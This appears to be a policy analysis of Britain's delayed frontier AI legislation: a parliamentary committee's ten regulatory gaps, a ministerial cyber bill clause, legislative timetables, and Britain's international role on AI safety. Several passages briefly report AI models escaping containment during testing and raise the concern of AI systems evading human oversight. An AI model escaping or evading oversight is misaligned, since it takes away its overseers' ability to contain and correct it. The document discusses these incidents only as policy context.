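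A testing duty would have helped much less if the attackers used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, which are difficult to control once released. A developer releasing a model online from China has little reason to wait for UK testing. AISI had found that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, so strict rules for closed models would have given defenders a few extra months at most.

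AI may also have merely sped up an ordinary attack. Shortly beforehand, the NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but stressed that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and that organisations needed to get the basics right. If the DWP attack fits that description, maintaining the department's systems better would have protected it more than any rule for AI developers. The government had already begun such work in two pilot programmes, in which officials used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments, an average of 75 each. Narayan did not say whether the DWP was among them.

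The trend matters more than this one attack. In the exchange Byrne published, Burnham said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and organisations may have become quicker to suspect AI. But if most of the rise is real, a law that made frontier models slightly harder to misuse might by now be preventing a small share of a large number of attacks. The total benefit could be considerable even though nobody could show that the law would have stopped any particular attack.

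### The committee's ten gaps

The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth*, tests the postponed bill more systematically than the incidents do. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, so ministers can't easily dismiss its findings as opposition politics. The committee approved the report on 10 November and published it on 18 November, eight days before the attack on the DWP, so its list of ten gaps was not a reaction to that attack.

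The table compares three situations. The second column shows the narrow bill that the press reported in August 2024, which would have made the Seoul commitments binding and AISI an arm's-length body. The third column shows the clause that ministers proposed in October 2026 for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

| Gap identified by the committee | Frontier bill as reported in 2024 | October 2026 cyber clause | No law |
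|---|---|---|---|
| I. No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Partly closed: each company must set risk thresholds | Open | Companies set thresholds and can drop them |
| II. No statutory power of access to models | Open, except in the stronger version Computing reported | Partly closed: ministers could test some developers' systems | Access by consent |
| III. No independent verification of safety claims | Barely closed: companies must say whether outsiders took part | Partly closed: ministers could inspect some developers | Companies decide |
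| IV. Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Partly closed: companies must stop if they cannot stay below their own thresholds | Probably open | Companies decide |
| V. No safety evidence required before release | Partly closed: companies must assess risks and publish a framework | Partly closed: ministers could require tests | Companies decide |
| VI. No mandatory incident reporting | Open | Partly closed, depending on later regulations | No duty specific to AI developers |
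| VII. No power to restrict or halt deployment | Partly closed: a court could hold companies to their own promise | Unclear | No such power |
| VIII. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Open | Open | Companies decide |
| IX. Inadequate liability and redress | Open | Open | General civil law |
| X. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Open | Open | General employment law |

The narrow bill would have partly closed five of the ten gaps, mostly by holding companies to standards they had written for themselves, and left the other five open. Turning AISI into an arm's-length body would have closed none of them, because it would have given AISI no new powers. The campaign group ControlAI wanted to make AISI a regulator that could enforce safety standards.

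Incident reporting is the most important gap the bill would have left open. It is the measure most likely to have limited the harm from the escapes, and the Seoul commitments do not clearly require it. The bill would also have done little to improve containment. A prosecutor might have argued that OpenAI broke its own framework by testing a dangerous model in an insecure environment, but the case would have depended on how OpenAI had worded it.

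The committee objects in principle to letting companies set their own limits. It thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Ministers would then have to say, for example, how much a model may help with a cyber attack before its developer has to withhold it. No British government has tried to do this. AISI's scientists can inform the decision but have no mandate to make it.

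By postponing the bill, Britain lost the changes Parliament might have made to it as well as its original contents. A minister drafting the bill in 2024 had less reason to worry about what happens inside a developer's laboratory, so it is a little unfair to judge the original text by a list that MPs drew up after the summer of 2026. But MPs with a published bill in front of them could have proposed copying provisions from abroad. By the autumn of 2025 the EU and California had both passed laws that included incident reporting, and California's also protected whistleblowers.

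MPs and peers tried something similar with the cyber bill. A clause from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, set out in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have allowed for "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. Peers called for a comparable "kill switch" in September, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The committee still listed the lack of such a power among the gaps in November. The power would work on computers in Britain, but a model running in an American data centre could continue to attack British targets after ministers ordered a shutdown.

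### What the committee recommends

The committee doubts that any single approach would be enough, and thinks five may be needed together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights that gives people protection and remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

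It also wants the government to publish a strategy that explains how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

The duty to prevent harm would go furthest beyond what Labour planned in 2024. Under a law based on the Seoul commitments, a company that followed its own framework would have complied even if its model hurt somebody. Under a general duty, a court could ask whether the company had done enough to prevent the harm. The duty could cover an escape during a test as easily as a fault in a finished product, so it would avoid the dispute over research that has complicated enforcement in the EU. British health and safety law already works roughly this way, requiring employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable.

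The drawback is that a developer could spend heavily on safety and still not know whether it had complied with the duty. Employers know what the law expects because inspectors and courts have spent decades working it out, but nobody has established which precautions are reasonable for a frontier model. The duty therefore needs definitions of unacceptable harm, and their absence is the first gap on the committee's list. The duty would also be hard to enforce against a company with no assets in Britain.

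Criminal penalties for misuse would apply to people like the DWP's attackers, though hacking is already a crime and the government had named no suspect by early December. The digital rights framework and better liability rules would mainly help people after they had been harmed. They could also make companies more careful, but only if victims can prove which model was responsible, and even the government has not publicly identified a model in the DWP case.

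### The October clause

The clause ministers tabled on 19 October would reach AI developers through their customers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill also requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours and brings in tougher fines.

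Smith explains that if an energy company uses an AI model, or builds a tool on an open-weight one, the model and its developer could both count as a critical supplier under these rules, wherever the developer is based. Not every model the company uses would be critical. Staff could manage for a while without a chatbot that drafts letters, but a failure in a model that helps to balance the electricity grid might cut off thousands of homes. Models that no essential service uses, including most of those still in their developers' laboratories, would probably fall outside the clause.

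According to Smith, ministers would be largely free to decide when to inspect an AI company or test its systems. They could also make developers run their own tests and penalise those that refused. These powers are much stronger than anything in the narrow bill of 2024. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the more modest purpose of understanding how AI cyber security incidents occur and preventing them from recurring. A power that ministers use only after an incident would trouble developers much less than one they use before every launch.

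The regulations will determine which of these the clause becomes, and ministers haven't written them yet. They have promised to do so and to consult industry. A week before tabling the clause, they were still considering how organisations should report near misses and how the rules should deal with AI systems that evade human oversight. Until they decide, a developer can't tell whether the clause covers it or what tests it might have to run.

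The clause leaves it unclear whether ministers could stop a dangerous model, because sanctions for refusing an inspection are different from an order to withdraw a product. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the wider bill deals separately with ministerial directions where national security is at risk. Ministers might be able to use such a direction against a developer that counted as a critical supplier, but have announced no plan to do so.

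Smith's main complaint is that the clause would get too little scrutiny. The government introduced it at the last stage where substantial amendments were possible, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Commons had debated other new clauses to the bill on 16 June. This clause did not exist until four months later. MPs did get another opportunity when the bill returned from the Lords, but at that stage they vote on the peers' changes and can't go through the whole bill again.

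This complaint is justified. Ministers said on 12 October that they were considering changes, tabled the clause seven days later, and faced the debate Smith describes a week after that. They had an earlier opportunity to act in January, when PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier development, submitted evidence to Parliament about the risks of autonomous systems. Vallance argued in 2025 that it would be very wrong to rush a law on AI. By postponing a dedicated bill until incidents forced them to act, ministers rushed anyway, though the promised consultation gives them a chance to correct mistakes before any duties begin.

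The clause would also have done little about the incidents of 2026, even if it had been in force all year. Hugging Face is not a British essential service, and the models that escaped were still being tested. The bill does not cover government services, so it would not have applied to the DWP. After the attack, the government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover these services.

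The bill was nearly finished by then. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Six days later, the bill had still not become law. Even if Parliament passes it with the AI clause before the end of the year, developers will have no new duties until ministers consult on the regulations and Parliament approves them.

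### When a punctual law would have taken effect

The cyber bill is also the best guide to how long a frontier AI bill would have taken. The government announced both plans in the King's Speech of July 2024, and DSIT was responsible for both, but ministers went ahead with only the cyber bill. DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025) set out the proposed cyber measures the following April, while no comparable document appeared for frontier AI.

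Even so, the cyber bill progressed slowly. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, almost 16 months after the King's Speech, and MPs held their first full debate on it on 6 January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill 2024-26 Alert Sample*. The bill was in the Lords by the summer and still there in mid-October. By 30 November 2026, it had spent more than 12 months in Parliament, and more than 28 months had passed since the King's Speech.

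A law also needs time between its passage and the date its duties take effect. California gave developers about three months, and the EU gave them a year. The table applies both periods to three possible timetables for a British frontier law. The early start is assumed to be January 2025, six months after the King's Speech. The "cyber bill's pace" means 13 months in Parliament, the shortest time the cyber bill can now take.

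| Timetable | Introduced | Becomes law | Duties begin after 3 months | Duties begin after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber bill's pace throughout | November 2025 | December 2026 | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| Early start, then the cyber bill's pace | January 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 | February 2027 |
| Early start, then six months in Parliament | January 2025 | July 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |

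Only two of the six starting dates fall before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its escape, and only three before the attack on the DWP. If the frontier bill had moved as fast as the cyber bill, it would not have affected any event of 2026.

The middle row is probably the most realistic. A narrow bill for a handful of companies would have been shorter than the cyber bill, which covers several industries, and ministers could have introduced it sooner. But it would have been more controversial, because the peers who fought over copyright in the 2025 data bill would surely have tried again. DSIT's officials would also have had to prepare two technical bills at once, which might have delayed both.

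On that timetable, the duties would have begun in May 2026 if developers had three months to prepare, and in February 2027 if they had a year. Enforcement could have come later, as in the EU, where the Commission had to wait a year before it could impose fines.

Some invented but plausible numbers show how little of the blame for a particular escape can fall on the postponement. Suppose there was one chance in three that the duties would have begun in time, one chance in two that the bill would have made testing compulsory, and one chance in ten that compulsory testing would have prevented the escape. The chance that a punctual bill would have prevented it is then:

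1/3 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/60, or just under 2%

A critic could reasonably choose higher figures, particularly if Parliament had added rules on containment and reporting. Raising the last figure to one in three would give a chance of about 6%. But to get above 50%, the critic would have to assume an early, strong and effective bill, and the press reports and the cyber bill's progress make that combination unlikely.

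The same timetable makes further delay look more harmful to safety. If ministers introduced a frontier bill in January 2027 and it moved through Parliament at the cyber bill's pace, it would become law in February 2028. Its duties would begin in May 2028, or in February 2029 if developers had a year to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI replaced their leading models several times in 2026, so the law would apply to systems many generations beyond those that escaped. AISI wrote to Burnham on 29 November that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It described this conclusion as highly uncertain. But if ministers wait for certainty, a law would then take at least another year, and probably longer, to come into effect.

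## The diplomatic record: Britain's claim to lead on frontier AI safety

Ministers are also holding back a frontier AI law because they want an international agreement first. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), they hope to get one in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The plan will work only if other governments listen to Britain. Critics think those governments listen less than they did in 2023, and partly blame the lack of a bill.

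Politicians use "leadership" to mean four things: bringing governments together, knowing more than other countries about testing models, writing rules that others copy, and changing what developers do. The word is too vague to check without separating these meanings. Britain's record varies a great deal between them, and so does the difference a bill could have made.

### From Bletchley Park to the Paris Call

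Britain did its best work as a convener at the start, with the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the summit as the first high-level political process on advanced AI and its safety, and reports that 29 states, including China, backed its declaration. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* was critical. It took one participant's plea for a network of national safety institutes, made after governments had signed the declaration, as a sign that the agreements were weak. Ten governments launched such a network a year later, which weakens that criticism.

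The summit also launched an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio with advice from experts from about 30 countries. The report appeared in an interim version in May 2024, a full version in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. AISI provided the secretariat throughout, so this part of Britain's role continued through two changes of prime minister and the postponement of the bill.

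Britain co-hosted the second summit with South Korea, France hosted the third in February 2025 and India hosted the fourth in February 2026. Handing over as planned was not a loss for Britain, but the agenda drifted away from Britain's. The Bletchley meeting was called an "AI Safety Summit", the Paris meeting an "AI Action Summit" and the New Delhi meeting an "AI Impact Summit".

In Paris, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain refused. The government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. This was a reasonable objection from a country that cared about severe risks, which the statement barely covered. But the United States also refused, and Vance had just attacked foreign regulation at the same summit, so Britain appeared to be following Washington.

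Three days later Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute. According to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), the government had used "AI safety" in 2023 to mean preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Kyle said the renamed institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyber attacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Birtwistle's complaint that this narrowed the institute's scope is fair on social harms. The change was smaller than it sounded for frontier models, because AISI kept studying misalignment, which is not a security problem in the ordinary sense. The new name may have done more damage abroad, where several countries had named their own institutes after the British one.

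By November 2026 France was convening the talks on AI safety. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Sources differ on whether Britain signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), last updated that evening, lists six states, not including Britain, but describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists the same six. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

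The Dutch list is probably right, because it is the later of the two official lists and its text includes a reference to "verification" that also appears in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) but not in the Canadian copy. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's account of the meeting, does not mention a signature, but officials released it about two hours before the French published the text. One reason for caution is that the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, so either the company withdrew or someone made a mistake.

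If Britain signed, it made promises that it cannot yet keep under its own law. The signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Britain has no authority with that power over frontier developers. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the Commons committee's list of gaps includes weak whistleblower protection. The Call is not binding, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

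### Expertise that other countries borrow

Britain's claim is strongest on technical knowledge, where the delay seems to have done the least harm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help, and that safety organisations around the world use AISI's testing tools. The Commons committee, which is critical of the government, calls AISI "an internationally recognised centre of expertise".

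Being first gives Britain less of an advantage each year. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia as founders of the international network, and adds that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since created institutes. It describes the result as "a cacophony rather than solutions", with the G7, the EU, the United States and the United Nations all running separate projects. A body that can show others how to test a model is useful in these conditions, even if it cannot tell them what to do.

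Other governments still want that help. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which their institutes will share information about frontier risks and work together on technical standards. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. On 30 November Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries too. The Budget had just committed another £500 million to frontier testing, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to AISI.

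A frontier AI bill would have added little to this expertise directly, but it could have protected the access the expertise depends on. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see AISI's reliance on developers' goodwill for that access as the main threat to its way of working. A foreign government has less reason to ask AISI about the newest models if AISI has not seen them.

### Who wrote the first binding rules

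The EU and California set the first binding rules for frontier developers in Europe and America. Critics see this as a loss for Britain. The Tony Blair Institute said in 2024 that getting the AI bill right was vital to Britain's position as a global leader in the field.

The dates weaken the complaint. The EU's AI Act came into force less than a month after Labour took office, so no British bill could have preceded it. Only an unusually quick British bill would have become law before California's SB 53, and then by about two months. On the most likely timetable, Britain would have come third, with its bill becoming law five months after Newsom signed SB 53.

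The law could still have mattered even if it came third. Many of the countries that copied AISI, like Britain, have a testing institute with no right to test. A short British Act that gave AISI compulsory access and kept it separate from the regulator would have been a more useful template for them than the EU's long statute, which assumes a large market and an enforcement office in Brussels. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether Labour's bill would have included compulsory access, or whether Japan or Kenya would have wanted it.

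Britain wrote the Seoul commitments, which were not law but shaped later rules in the EU and California. The Paris Call also cites them.

Narayan went further at the Labour conference, saying that Britain's energy supply and copyright law already amounted to an effective ban on superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Breese observes that such a ban would be a world first. Other countries are unlikely to copy it, however, because it would depend partly on a shortage of electricity.

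### The King and the companies

Developers have treated Britain inconsistently. They have changed safeguards after AISI found weaknesses, but in September 2026 at least one launched a model that AISI had not seen. They still come when Britain invites them. King Charles gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland that same month, and on 4 December he brought them to Buckingham Palace for the publication of the Dumfries House Principles. The New Indian Express' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) describes this as the second such visit in three months.

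LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the companies that agreed to the ten principles. The companies accept that AI should serve people and the environment, that its benefits should be shared fairly, and that humans should remain responsible for the most serious decisions. In *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, written for the house's own website, D'Cruz (2026) calls the principles a framework for human-centred and environmentally conscious AI.

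Ministers did not negotiate the pledges, although LaCasse's title credits the UK with securing them. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs conferences on international affairs, arranged confidential discussions after the September meeting, and the text grew out of them, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the foundation also said the principles do not prescribe a system of regulation.

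The Seoul pledges called for a document by a deadline, so auditors could check who missed it. A promise to share AI's benefits fairly seems hard to audit. The principles show that a royal invitation still attracts the heads of the largest companies, which few middle-sized countries could match, but the principles do not give AISI access to models.

### Asking others for rules Britain does not have

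Four days before the ceremony, Burnham had set out his own principles for governments to agree on. The critics' argument about credibility applies most directly to these principles, because British law requires little of what they describe.

| Burnham's principle | British law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | No duty to contain models during training or tests, and no general power to stop one |
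| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | No reporting duty specific to AI developers |
| Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks | AISI tests with consent |
| The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Criminal law punishes misuse such as hacking, but developers have no specific duty to prevent it |

A minister in Delhi or Brasília could reasonably ask why their country should accept duties that Britain has put off imposing for more than two years. Britain also has no experience of running a system of binding rules that it could share. EU officials can explain what happened when the AI Office demanded documents from OpenAI, and Californian officials can describe the reporting rules that missed the Hugging Face incident, but British officials can describe only what companies agreed to do.

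Breese also criticises Britain for presenting itself as a leader on AI rules while its own politicians disagree about how far rules should go and which risks matter most. Some want to concentrate on catastrophe and others on harms people already suffer. A published bill would have forced ministers to choose, or at least to show other governments which risks they thought needed legislation.

A respectable reply is that Britain was right to build AISI before passing a law. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that things began to change only when it appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. Before Bletchley, O’Sullivan (2023), in *AI Safety Summit*, had likewise urged Britain to take on a "problem-solving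 role" in the global effort.

The account of the factory inspectorate is accurate, but it supports the critics at least as much. Parliament created the inspectorate through the Factory Act of 1833, and inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI depends on AI companies to give it access.

Bletchley is the better evidence for Narayan's side. Britain's influence as a convener peaked in 2023, when it had no frontier AI law and no plan to introduce one soon, and other governments did not seem to mind. The comparison is not quite fair to the critics, though, because nobody else had such a law in force in 2023 either. By 2026 the EU and California did, and Britain's lack of one had begun to look like an omission.

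### Neutral between Washington and Beijing?

In September, Burnham argued for British leadership by telling reporters that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China, together with AISI's knowledge, made it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). A broker does not need the strictest laws, and might even do better without them, because neither the United States nor China could then accuse it of trying to impose its own statute on everyone else.

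However, Britain's neutrality is easy to doubt. In the UN speech that followed, Burnham promised a single set of global principles and standards but also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. Only hours earlier, Trump had told the assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Britain had also sided with Washington in refusing to sign the Paris statement, which China signed, and AISI had worked with its American counterpart on testing a Chinese model. A Chinese diplomat would probably see Britain as a competent American ally that is useful to talk to but not neutral.

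Expertise may give Britain more bargaining power than neutrality does. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Britain could offer the United States and China its strengths in AI infrastructure and chips in return for their capabilities. AISI's testing skill could serve the same purpose, and American officials have already shown some interest in it. This argument supports investing in science and industry, which Britain could do with or without a frontier AI law.

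Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House analysis from December, that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of both the United States and China. If that is right, the missing bill matters less than critics suppose, since a British Act would hardly have persuaded Trump to accept global rules. The bill's absence matters more with countries such as Canada, Japan or India, which have to decide whether to follow Britain, the EU or nobody. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that these middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and that Britain should help them do so.

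### The plans for the G20

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, built around his four principles. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, so that governments can discuss them there. The Commons committee hopes for something more formal, and describes the moment as "a window of opportunity" in its chapter on British leadership. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its G20 presidency.

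The G20 presidency rotates among members, so holding it is not itself a sign of leadership. But the forum has advantages, because China and the United States both belong to it and its members have discussed AI for years without an open quarrel. Turobov (2025), at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that their passages on AI governance never used the language of competition, race or rivalry. He reads this as a deliberate effort to keep AI governance separate from great-power politics.

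A less hopeful reading is that G20 members have to agree on every word, so drafters leave out anything contentious and the texts end up vague. The documents also all date from before Trump's return. A compact that every member could sign in 2027 might say little more than the Bletchley Declaration did.

Ministers want to agree the compact before legislating, which would also delay any legal duties on companies. G20 agreements are not legally binding, and even a treaty would normally need an Act of Parliament before British courts could enforce its duties on a company. If leaders agreed the compact at the end of 2027 and ministers introduced a bill in January 2028, its duties would begin in May 2029 at the earliest, assuming it moved at the cyber bill's pace. That is a year later than if ministers introduced the bill in January 2027.

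Britain could legislate and negotiate at the same time. Parliament could consider a short bill that left the technical standards to secondary legislation, so that ministers could adopt whatever the G20 agreed. Narayan's speech is consistent with this, since he promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Ministers could fairly worry that a British text would harden positions before the talks began, but it could also give the talks a starting point, as the Seoul commitments did for later laws.

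### Other explanations for lost influence

Britain clearly has less influence in some of these areas than it did at the Bletchley summit, but there are two strong explanations other than the missing bill.

One is American policy. Britain refused the Paris statement, renamed its institute and reportedly delayed the bill within the same two weeks of February 2025, just after Trump's return. The three decisions look more like effects of a common cause than evidence that the delay damaged Britain's standing. American pressure has continued since. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks on the Tech Prosperity Deal restarted in February 2026 but remained stuck on Britain's digital tax and online safety rules, while Washington threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. American companies had announced £31 billion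 of investment alongside the deal. A government in that position would have been careful about AI diplomacy with or without a frontier law.

Changes of government are the other factor. Britain has had three prime ministers since the Bletchley summit. Sunak made AI safety a personal cause, Starmer put more weight on growth, and Burnham broke up the department that knew most about the subject within days of taking office. Foreign officials had to get to know new ministers each time, which a statute would not have prevented.

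In 2026 Finland promoted a declaration calling for AI to stay under human control and for mandatory measures before models are released. Britain had not signed it by 22 September (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*), and this is the most likely sign that the missing bill weakened Britain's claim to lead. With such measures already in law, Britain could have signed without changing anything, but because it relied on consent, it would have been endorsing a policy it had declined to adopt. Burnham may also have had another reason not to sign, since he met Trump for the first time as prime minister that day and intended to reassure him that Britain would take a measured approach to AI.
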